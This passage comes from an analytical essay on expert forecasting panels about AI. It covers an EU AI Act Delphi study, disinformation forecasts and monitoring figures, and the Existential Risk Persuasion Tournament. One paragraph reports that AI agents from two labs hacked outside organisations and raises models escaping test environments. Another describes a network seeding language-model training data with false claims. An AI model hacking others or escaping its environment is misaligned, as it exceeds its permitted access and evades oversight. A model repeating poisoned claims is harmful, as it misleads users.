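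Saeri and colleagues also cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus as support, and describe their results as consistent with such estimates "within an order of magnitude". This standard is loose, since any figure between 1.28 and 100 per cent is within a factor of ten of 12.8 per cent. The Metaculus question also used different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

The business school MIT Sloan describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The risk guidelines that the paper cites were written for dams, whose engineers can study past failures. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues more cautiously call 10 per cent a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. But a lower probability would not necessarily make AI risk tolerable. A 0.35 per cent chance of 800 million deaths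 gives an average of 2.8 million deaths, compared with 215,000 for a 21.5 per cent chance of one million.

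## A European panel on AI rules that looked for disagreement

Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm AI would do with and without new precautions. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues, from the think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku, asked a European panel two questions that Saeri and colleagues had not, which precautions governments should take and which they were likely to take. Their study is a Policy Delphi, a method designed to bring out disagreement. It mainly concerns the AI Act, a European Union law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The EU published the Act in July 2024, a few weeks after the panel finished, and has since amended it, so we can compare the panel's expectations with events.

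### Who answered

The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire in April and May 2024, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Only 12 people answered both, so 29 took part in all, one in seven of those invited. Three of the 29 worked in industry, and none of them answered both questionnaires. Ojanen and colleagues accept that this may have made the panel more favourable to regulation.

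The panel was so small that one person's answer in the first round shifts a percentage by about 4.5 points. The researchers asked which AI risks mattered most for democratic societies and let each person pick up to three of eight. Twelve people (55 per cent) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten (46 per cent) chose disinformation and nine (41 per cent) chose discrimination. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI, perhaps because the question was about democracy. Several wrote that near-term harm to society worried them more than the long-term survival of humanity.

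### What the experts expected and what they wanted

In the first round, the experts rated each of eight statements about the future on two scales from 1 to 5, one for how likely it was to come true and one for how desirable that would be. An expert asked only about likelihood may exaggerate a policy's chances to show support for it. With two ratings, the expert can support the policy and still rate it as unlikely.

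| Statement | Probability | Desirability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | +1.47 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 | +1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 | +0.86 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | +0.68 |
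| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models | 2.68 | 3.33 | +0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 | +0.60 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 2.64 | 1.86 | −0.78 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 | −2.51 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference a "desirability-probability gap", and their main example is citizen participation, which the experts clearly wanted more of than they expected to get. But in their conclusion they call such policies "most improbable", which is too strong. The average probability rating for citizen participation was 2.82, only 0.18 below the neutral point of the scale, with a standard error of about 0.24. The panel rated restricting large models as the least probable policy, and was only mildly enthusiastic about it.

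The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because a 4 for "likely" and a 4 for "desirable" do not measure the same thing. Averages can also hide opposite patterns. If one expert gives a policy 5 for desirability and 5 for probability, and another gives it 3 and 1, the averages are 4 and 3. The averages are the same if the first expert gives 5 and 1 and the second gives 3 and 5. In the first case the policy's stronger supporter is optimistic about its chances, which may be wishful thinking, and in the second the stronger supporter is pessimistic. The paper does not report which pattern its panel showed.

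Experts can call a policy desirable without giving anything up, so the researchers also asked the panel to rank five priorities for AI governance. Transparent, fair and trustworthy AI came first and citizen participation came last. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts who have to choose prefer technical rules, perhaps because they doubt that participation is feasible. But the rank totals of the 21 experts who answered were so close (59, 63, 63, 64 and 66) that they barely support any order. They give a Kendall's W of about 0.006, which means almost no agreement. At least a quarter of the experts put transparency first and at least a quarter put it last. This disagreement was a notable result for a study looking for it, but the paper presents the ranking as a sign of agreement.

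Its consensus labels can mislead in the same way, because the researchers added up whichever two neighbouring answers were most popular. On restrictions for large models, 41 per cent answered "unlikely" and 41 per cent "neutral", which the paper calls a high consensus.

### Enforcement, industry and rivalry

In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep European AI rules useful as the technology changed. Sufficient resources for national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, averaged 4.44 out of 5, with 12 of the 18 respondents giving the top score. Updating the rules through secondary legislation averaged 3.94. A "technology-neutral" definition, which avoids tying the law to one kind of AI, averaged 3.61, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, came last at 3.39.

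This is the basis for the study's main conclusion, that enforcement matters more than wording. The researchers had invited officials from the Commission department that houses the AI Office, who have an interest in its budget, but only five officials answered the second round, too few to explain the result on their own. A weakness of the question is that it didn't make experts choose between priorities. They could call both inspectors and clear definitions very important, so we don't know what they would have said if more of one had meant less of the other.

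Eighty per cent of the panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One expert wrote that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable", and said that developers in Britain had promised early access to their models for testing and then not provided it. The British panel had the same worry about rivalry, but it led the European panel to prefer one policy over another.

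It also shaped the answers on industrial policy. The experts strongly favoured public infrastructure for AI, such as shared computing power (4.42), and tougher competition rules for dominant companies (4.32). They were lukewarm about building up large European AI companies (2.79). One argued that a large European company would face the same competitive pressures as an American one, so citizens would not necessarily be better off. Another wanted Europe to abandon the "AI race mentality" and ask what its societies need.

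On global cooperation, the panel preferred technical standards (3.63) and international agreements (3.58) to the United Nations (2.79), which some thought too slow. It was divided on whether cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced models. One expert called this focus too narrow but thought it might make cooperation possible. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that fear of losing the race makes desirable rules look unrealistic. That would explain part of the gap, but they did not ask the panel about it directly.

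Among the forums, experts disagreed most about a new scientific body for AI, with a standard deviation of 1.57 on the five-point scale. The questionnaire's examples were an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research, and an equivalent of CERN, which runs a giant laboratory. One expert wanted a CERN for AI with €100 billion over ten years. Some of the disagreement may come from grouping the two together in one question, since an expert could support a review panel but think a laboratory on that scale a waste of money.

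### A Delphi without revision

A third round could have separated the two proposals, but the study had already departed from normal Delphi practice in the second. The facilitators let seven newcomers join, mentioned only general findings from the first round instead of sending the panel its full results, and did not ask anyone to reconsider an answer.

They give several reasons. The first round had produced too much text to send back, and the second was meant to examine specific policies. New members would have had no earlier answers to revise. Above all, they wanted to collect as many views as possible without pushing people towards a group opinion. That last reason makes sense for a Policy Delphi, but feedback doesn't have to push people towards agreement. A facilitator can send out the best arguments on each side without showing which is more popular.

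The researchers saw no systematic difference between the ratings of newcomers and returning members. With groups this small, they could have missed quite a large one. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, as many of these did, the difference between the averages of 12 and 7 people has a standard error of:

√(1/12 + 1/7) ≈ 0.48

The groups could therefore differ by nearly a full point on a five-point scale without the difference standing out from chance.

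Without revision, the study is a pair of linked surveys, which still has some advantages over a single questionnaire. The experts did not know who else was taking part, they could explain every rating, and the facilitators used the first round to improve the second, for example by dropping ranking questions that people had found difficult. But no expert had to answer another's argument. In the first round, someone from industry called the AI Act "too complex", with definitions that were too broad, while a think-tank expert was hopeful because the law contains ways to change it. In a full Policy Delphi, each would have read the other's case and replied. Here we know that they disagreed, but not whether they would still have disagreed after such an exchange, or about what.

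This also limits what the study shows about the method. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a Policy Delphi is uniquely suited to AI governance, but they did not compare it with an ordinary survey or a conventional Delphi. They also found more consensus than they had expected.

### The AI Act since 2024

Nobody asked the panel whether the AI Act would take effect on time, and much of it did not. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the rules for "high-risk" AI were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

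In the preamble to the new law, the European Union blames late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for the Act only in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

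All this supports the panel's view that a law depends on the institutions behind it. But the panel put standardisation with industry fifth out of six factors, and missing standards turned out to be one of the main reasons for the delay. The question was about keeping the rules flexible, though, and a factor can matter little for that and still cause delays.

The panel also gave little weight to the argument that helped drive the changes. Supporters of the Omnibus said it would simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness. In 2024 the experts had ranked the danger of stifling innovation last among seven emerging issues, and only three of 22 had named excessive regulation among the EU's main gaps. They were giving their own priorities, not predicting those of politicians, so this was not strictly a failed forecast. A panel with more people from industry might still have warned that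 this argument would matter. The delay did not satisfy critics of the Act. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the Omnibus mostly bought time.

Ojanen and colleagues feared that the Omnibus might take enforcement tools away from the authorities. But they cite a companion proposal on data and privacy law. The AI amendments are in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The final AI law postpones duties for companies but gives the AI Office more to supervise, including AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its preamble directs the Commission to provide adequate staff and money but gives no figure.

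The panel's concern looks best founded when it comes to staffing. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people. Eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

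The office has at least begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel's statement about a powerful AI Office covers the period until 2029, so its cautious average of 3.23 could still prove too high or too low.

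Those incidents also show why enforcement may not always matter more than wording. AI agents from both companies had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, more inspectors will not help until legislators change the text. This is the kind of regulatory gap that 81 per cent of the panel expected the speed of AI development to cause. The postponed rules are a weaker example, because slow standards bodies and governments delayed them.

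The EU has largely taken the approach to self-regulation that the panel opposed. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

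So far, events have matched the panel's doubts about global governance, though its forecast runs to the end of the decade. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the United States opposes international regulation, while the EU supports a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway proposed and 20 other countries signed.

Citizen participation is the hardest to score, because the statement had no deadline and "such as citizen panels" could cover many things. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected a co-chair from a civil-society organisation. The forum represents organised groups rather than ordinary citizens, and the Act had provided for it before the panel gave its ratings, but a generous scorer might still count this as participation.

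## Panels on AI-made disinformation and what followed

In 2025, ATHENA, a research project funded by the European Union, published a forecast by 27 European experts that foreign disinformation would rise sharply within three to five years, helped by AI. Deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos and recordings, had less impact on the 2024 elections than many people had feared. Monitors have counted many more AI-made fakes since then, but there is much less evidence about whether they change what people believe.

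### The ATHENA forecast

ATHENA ran a mini-Delphi, a shortened version of the method, on "foreign information manipulation and interference", the EU's term for deliberate, coordinated deception by foreign states and other groups. ADAPT Centre's *Experts Warn of "Disinformation Explosion" Fueled by AI, ATHENA Project Finds* (2025) reports that the panel predicted such manipulation would "grow exponentially". The experts named AI, social media algorithms, closed messaging apps and microtargeting as the main tools. They thought foreign campaigns could destabilise democracies, undermine scientific consensus, incite violence, harass minorities and manipulate financial markets.

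The announcement gives no probabilities and no count of how many of the 27 agreed, and leaves the details to a consensus report by Pedro Cavalcante and David Wright. "Exponentially" is also imprecise, because strictly it means growth by the same proportion in each period, whatever that proportion is. Over five years, exponential growth could raise the total by 28 per cent, at 5 per cent a year, or multiply it by 32, if it doubles every year.

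*Expert Foresight on AI-Driven Disinformation*, a short article about the study from December 2025, instead describes a forecast of a substantial short-term rise in *AI-powered* disinformation, particularly synthetic media and foreign influence operations. AI-powered disinformation could easily rise sharply without any growth in foreign manipulation. This would happen if foreign propagandists replaced their human writers with language models and published the same amount as before.

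The forecast period ends between 2028 and 2030. ATHENA was due to end on 31 October 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab, one of the project's partners, so somebody else will probably have to check the forecast.

### Growing pessimism

*Conspiracy theories and misinformation in digital media* (Mahl, Kessler and colleagues, 2025) reports what specialists expected in an earlier Delphi study, run in three waves between May and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Of the 120 people invited, 47 answered the first questionnaire and 26 the second. The third wave was a two-day workshop for nine experts on Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

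Of the 47 experts, 22 expected the situation to get worse, 20 expected it to stay the same and five expected it to improve. This near-even split between "worse" and "the same" contrasts with the strong consensus that Mahl and colleagues describe in the experts' assessments as a whole. The experts also disagreed about how bad things already were. One saw a "veritable conspiracy theory panic", while another thought people still underestimated the danger. Since all 47 answered, the forecast must come from the first wave, before anyone had received feedback. The later waves concentrated on priorities and remedies.

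Whether the 2022 panel was more pessimistic than respondents to an earlier survey depends on which answers count as pessimistic. In the earlier survey, conducted in 2017 by the Pew Research Center and Elon University and cited by Mahl and colleagues, 51 per cent were pessimistic about efforts to improve the information environment and 49 per cent expected an improvement. On the 2022 panel, 89 per cent did not expect an improvement, including the 47 per cent who expected things to get worse.

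Larger surveys suggest that pessimism has grown since. In June 2025 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) surveyed 438 researchers from 76 countries. It questioned them only once, so this was not a Delphi study. The panel's report, *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), found that 72 per cent expected the information environment to worsen, up from 63 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2023. These results are good evidence of the field's mood, but they do not show that the 2023 respondents were right, because nobody has defined what a worse information environment would look like. The IPIE also says that researchers in the field are under great pressure, which may affect their outlook.

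### Agreement about remedies

Specialists agree more readily about remedies, at least when they don't have to choose between them. For *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* (2024), Kruger, Saletta and colleagues invited 304 people. Of these, 66 people from 20 countries took part, most of them based in Australia. The panel first submitted 791 ideas about remedies, obstacles and research, which the facilitators condensed into 84 statements. Members discussed the statements for ten days in an online forum, where 34 of them left 243 comments. Finally, 42 people rated the statements.

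Of those 42, 93 per cent agreed that investing in research was an effective strategy. Regulating social media companies, teaching media literacy and raising awareness in schools each got 90 per cent, and cooperation between sectors got 86. Kruger and colleagues write that the panel considered research the most effective strategy, but it led regulation by only one person, 39 to 38. The percentages also show how many experts thought a strategy would work, not how well, so a panel could agree unanimously on a strategy that its members expected to help only slightly.

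When the experts chose up to five priorities for the next five years, regulation came first. Raising awareness in schools and improving media literacy were each chosen 22 times, but half of those who chose awareness ranked it first, compared with 14 per cent of those who chose media literacy. The two strategies had been rated equally. Because the experts rated the statements only after the discussion, the study can't show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

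*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), a later survey, found the same pattern. Its 54 experts, who answered a single questionnaire between July 2025 and March 2026, seemed to disagree about which remedies should come first rather than whether they work. Kruger's panel also listed poor understanding of the causes and effects of disinformation among the biggest obstacles to fighting it, which is a reason to be cautious about all such ratings.

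### The elections of 2024

More people could vote in 2024 than in any previous year, so it was an unusually good test of whether fears about deepfakes were justified. *Expert Foresight on AI-Driven Disinformation* concludes that deepfakes and other AI-made disinformation had less overall impact than anticipated. Its sources include "The Apocalypse That Wasn't", an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. AI also had helpful uses in the campaigns, such as checking facts and engaging voters.

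The most alarming warnings were wrong, but it is hard to say by how much. Someone who predicted a "wave" of deepfakes could have expected them to decide a national election, or expected thousands to circulate with little effect. One quiet year also doesn't show that later years will be quiet, particularly when the technology is improving so quickly.

The experience of 2024 does not seem to have calmed specialists much. In the survey of 54 experts, which began around mid-2025, election interference by deepfake video was still the top urgent risk, at 78 per cent. The experts may have been right to discount 2024, since video generators had become far better, or they may have kept worrying about the most vivid danger. They also consistently singled out voice-cloning fraud for regulation. This kind of fraud can succeed with a single victim.

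### What monitors have counted since

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checking organisations across the EU, publishes the most regular figures on AI-made disinformation in Europe. Its coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network surveys its members each month about the disinformation they have found. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reported a record for October, and EDMO (2026) reported another for December. The share of disinformation made with AI was almost as high the following June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

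| Month | Organisations | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI-made content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The share rose between October and June because fact-checkers published fewer articles about everything else, while the number of articles on AI-made content was the same in both months. December's larger number came from more organisations. The share also fell to about 11 per cent in May 2026 before rising again, so the figures fit a rise during 2025 followed by a plateau better than they fit exponential growth.

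They also count fact-checking articles rather than pieces of disinformation, so a video debunked by two organisations is counted twice and a fake that nobody checks is not counted at all. Not all of the disinformation is foreign, or even political. EDMO thinks the rise in June was probably due to a fashion for AI-made videos of football fans, often sexualised women, during the men's World Cup. Some of that month's other fakes resemble what the ATHENA panel feared, such as doctored "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks.

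The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025 (EEAS, 2026). Each incident is a deliberate attempt to deceive and may involve many accounts and posts. AI was involved in 147 of them (27 per cent), up 259 per cent from 41 in 2024. This increase is the best support so far for the forecast of more AI-powered disinformation. According to the EEAS, Russian and Chinese operations now routinely use AI to write and translate articles, clone voices and produce video.

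A foreword to the EEAS report describes this rise as exponential, but two annual figures can't establish that, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two positive numbers. The trend also couldn't last long. If the number of AI incidents grew by the same factor again and the total stayed at 540, about 98 per cent of incidents would involve AI in 2026, leaving almost no room for further growth. The measure would then stop being useful, because it would barely distinguish one incident from another.

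The EEAS warns that the incidents are not representative and that its analysts do not cover all regions or languages. About 88 per cent of the material came from the social network X, partly because data from X are easier to obtain. Analysts could not attribute 65 per cent of the incidents to any state, though these showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Some of the increase may therefore come from changes in where analysts looked or how well they recognised AI.

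The findings on impact are less alarming, because much of the AI-made material in 2025 was of low quality and few real users engaged with it. The EEAS cites two operations linked to Russia, Storm-1516 and Overload, whose AI videos an average viewer could easily recognise as fake. The operators seem to care more about keeping up a constant flow than about persuading a particular audience. This is closer to the experience of 2024 than to talk of an explosion of disinformation that destabilises democracies.

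However, monitors can only count the fakes they recognise. If an operation produced a hundred crude videos and five perfect ones, monitors might detect only the crude ones, and analysts would conclude that its work was unconvincing. A fall in detected fakes could also mean that fakes had improved. The EEAS describes some impersonation videos, including those from the Moldovan elections of 2025, as increasingly sophisticated and credible.

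### Supply, exposure, belief and behaviour

Much of the disagreement about AI-made disinformation comes from treating four quantities as one. Supply is how much of it people produce. Exposure is how many people see it. Belief is how far it changes what they think is true, and behaviour is how far it changes what they do. For a simple case in which every item reaches different people, we can write:

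people who act differently = N × v × b × a

N is the number of items, v is the average number of people who see each one, b is the share of viewers whose beliefs change, and a is the share of those viewers who then act differently. Suppose 10,000 fake videos reach 500 people each, 1 per cent of the viewers believe them, and 2 per cent of the believers change their vote. The videos reach 5 million people, mislead 50,000 and change 1,000 votes.

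If AI lets people make ten times as many videos but the average audience falls to 50, the number of changed votes is still 1,000. Some fall in the average audience is quite likely, because people do not have ten times as many hours to watch videos. The number of incidents involving AI in the EEAS sample rose about 3.6-fold, so a 72 per cent fall in the average audience would have left total exposure unchanged. The EEAS reports low engagement in 2025, but a low average in one year doesn't show whether total exposure rose or fell.

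The average can also be misleading, since a single video with 5 million viewers produces as much exposure as all 10,000 in the example but adds only one to a count of fakes. This is one reason a low overall number is only partly reassuring before an election.

Belief is harder to measure than exposure. Mahl and colleagues point out that more misinformation online does not automatically lead more people to accept it, and that a correlation between seeing it and acting on it need not be causal. Someone who already dislikes a politician is more likely to follow accounts that share fakes about that politician, and would probably have voted against the politician anyway. To tell correlation from causation, researchers have to show the material to a randomly chosen group and compare its members with people who did not see it. Monitoring reports can't make this comparison, no matter how many incidents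 they list.

AI has also created a way to spread disinformation that counts of views and shares miss. The EEAS suspects a Russian network called Portal Kombat of publishing huge amounts of low-quality text in many languages to get it into the training data of language models. If this works, a chatbot could repeat a false claim to someone who has never visited the network's websites. The user would not see a suspicious post, and might trust the claim more because it came from a chatbot they use every day.

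The British panel's forecast that truth will be harder to tell from fiction, which eight of the ten experts with an opinion accepted, names none of the four quantities. It is closest to belief, but it needs a test of its own. One possible measure is:

D = share of genuine items judged genuine − share of fakes judged genuine

Suppose people accept 80 per cent of genuine videos and 30 per cent of fakes, so D, the difference between the two, is 50 points. After years of warnings they become more suspicious, and accept 60 per cent of genuine videos and 10 per cent of fakes. A test that used only fakes would show a large improvement, but D is still 50 points because people also reject twice as many genuine videos. Whether truth has become harder to recognise depends on which of these figures the forecaster meant.

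The panel of 272 experts had a related problem because its rating of false information combined deaths, financial losses and the breakdown of shared facts. Forecasters who think mainly about the supply of false information will usually be more alarmed than those who think about how people behave, and several rounds of feedback won't resolve the difference unless the facilitator asks about the two separately.

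### Warnings that change the outcome

Forecasts of disinformation can also help prevent the harm they predict. If a panel predicts many deepfakes before an election, platforms may hire more moderators, newspapers may prepare to check videos quickly, and voters may become more sceptical. The deepfakes then do less harm than the panel expected, partly because of its forecast.

Suppose deepfakes have an 80 per cent chance of seriously disrupting an election if nobody issues a warning, and publishing a probability *x* reduces this to 0.8 − 0.5*x*. A panel that publishes its honest estimate of 80 per cent cuts the real chance to 40 per cent, and will look too pessimistic over many elections. To be well calibrated, it would have to publish the value that remains true after publication:

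x = 0.8 − 0.5x, so x = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.53

This is the reverse of Gordon and Helmer's self-fulfilling forecast. In practice no panel knows how strongly people will react to its warning, so it can't do the calculation.

The same argument gives forecasters too easy an excuse, because they can claim that they were right if deepfakes arrive and that their warning worked if they do not. Warnings may have worked in 2024, but the low impact of deepfakes that year is not itself evidence that they did. Comparing similar elections with different levels of preparation would provide better evidence. A facilitator can also prevent the excuse by asking in advance for two probabilities, one for an election with specified defences and one for an election without them.

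Warnings about disinformation can also do harm. For *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (May 2024), Hendrix interviewed specialists who thought politicians and other elites were exaggerating the effects of disinformation, and that this helps propagandists and reduces trust in society. A foreign agency whose videos hardly anyone watched can present an alarmist report about them as proof of its power. People who constantly hear that they can't trust what they see may also stop believing genuine footage, as in the example above. The panel's forecast about truth and fiction would then come true for a reason the panel hadn't considered.

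### A question that could be resolved

A facilitator who wanted to test the ATHENA panel's view of AI-powered disinformation could ask for the probability of a yes to this question:

> Will at least 25 per cent of the fact-checking articles that EDMO's members in the EU and Norway publish during 2027 concern content that AI created or altered?

The measure is the number of such articles in all of EDMO's monthly reports for 2027, as first published, divided by the total number of articles in those reports. The question resolves on 31 March 2028 and is void if EDMO has published figures for fewer than ten months of 2027 by then.

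The geographical limit is needed because EDMO expanded its reports in July 2026 to include many countries outside the EU, though it still gives separate figures for the EU and Norway. Using a whole year reduces the effect of short-lived trends such as the World Cup videos. The combined share was about 14 per cent over the three months in the table, so 25 per cent would be a large but not absurd increase. An expert's probability should be high if they expect growth to continue as it did in 2025, and low if they think the share has levelled off.

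Even this question covers only supply as fact-checkers see it. The answer could also be yes because fact-checkers had become more interested in AI, or no because they had stopped mentioning it. To cover belief, the facilitator would need a separate question about D, and a research team would have to commit in advance to giving a representative sample the same kind of test every year, with new genuine and fake videos each time.

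## Forecasts of AI capability that can now be scored

Few Delphi studies of AI have produced forecasts that anyone can score. Alon and colleagues (2025) reviewed thirteen Delphi studies of AI's future from 2014 to 2024. Studies in this field often cover one profession and report which statements the panel agreed on. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Services by 2030* surveyed 27 experts in three rounds between September 2024 and March 2025, and reported no consensus on seven items. Because such panels report agreement rather than probabilities, a scorer in 2030 won't be able to tell how confident they were. Gerlich, Weir, Saeri, Ojanen and their colleagues asked the larger panels in earlier sections about harms, politics and policy, but not how likely an AI system was to reach a measured level of performance by a fixed date.

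*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) is a Delphi study of AI forecasting itself. Of the 32 specialists invited, who were mostly in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting, 15 took part. They answered four open questions and commented on a summary of everyone's replies. Twelve of them then rated the resulting research questions and methods for importance and feasibility. The study produced a research agenda and gave no dates for AI progress. One of the agenda's highest priorities was finding ways to validate forecasts, including those not yet fully resolved.

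The panel also thought statistical methods were more promising than expert judgment, but that the two were worth combining. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a supporting example. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

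### The persuasion tournament

Two later projects share some features with Delphi and also score forecasts for accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams, and then again after exchanging arguments. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, neither of which a Delphi facilitator would normally reward.

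By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. A common way to score a forecast of this kind is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of:

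(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

On AI, both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

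| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad, the specialists' probability gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gives 0.95. Both scores are very poor. They are close, even though the specialists thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. The logarithmic penalty, −ln p, separates the groups more clearly, at 2.5 for the specialists and 3.8 for the superforecasters.

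The other three rows have to be judged differently. If each percentage is the probability given to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50 per cent over many such questions, because half of all results should beat the median forecast. The specialists averaged 30 per cent and the superforecasters 12, so both groups underestimated progress, the specialists by less. Four questions are a small sample, though, and the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they count as fewer than four independent misses.

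Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group had expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists had expected faster progress in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This may partly explain why neither group was significantly more accurate overall.

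The tournament also supports the preference for statistics among Gruetzemacher's experts. Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited simple formulas because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

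### Extinction risk after months of argument

The participants disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent, and months of argument hardly brought the two estimates closer.

The disagreement has several possible explanations. Some specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon, where it is usually right to assume that dramatic events won't happen. Each side could read the other's case carefully and still trust its own starting point more. Neither side could expect to be proved wrong, because a forecast about 2100 won't resolve for decades and nobody could score it after human extinction.

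So far, forecasters' records of accuracy haven't helped outsiders decide whom to believe about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on those risks, and found correlations close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the accuracy score covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a participant with an excellent understanding of AI could still have got an average score. The most and least accurate groups were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so any link between skill and views would have been hard to detect.

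### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, started a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone answers every survey. The second, on science, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

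Like a Delphi study, the panel questions the same people repeatedly and collects their reasons, which came to more than 460,000 words in the first three surveys. But most surveys ask new questions instead of inviting members to revise old answers, and the organisers first repeated a question after nine months. For many quantities, members give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast. Murphy and colleagues could therefore separate uncertainty from disagreement, as in the variance formula earlier. Individual experts' uncertainty explained 49 per cent of the variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts explained the other 51 per cent.

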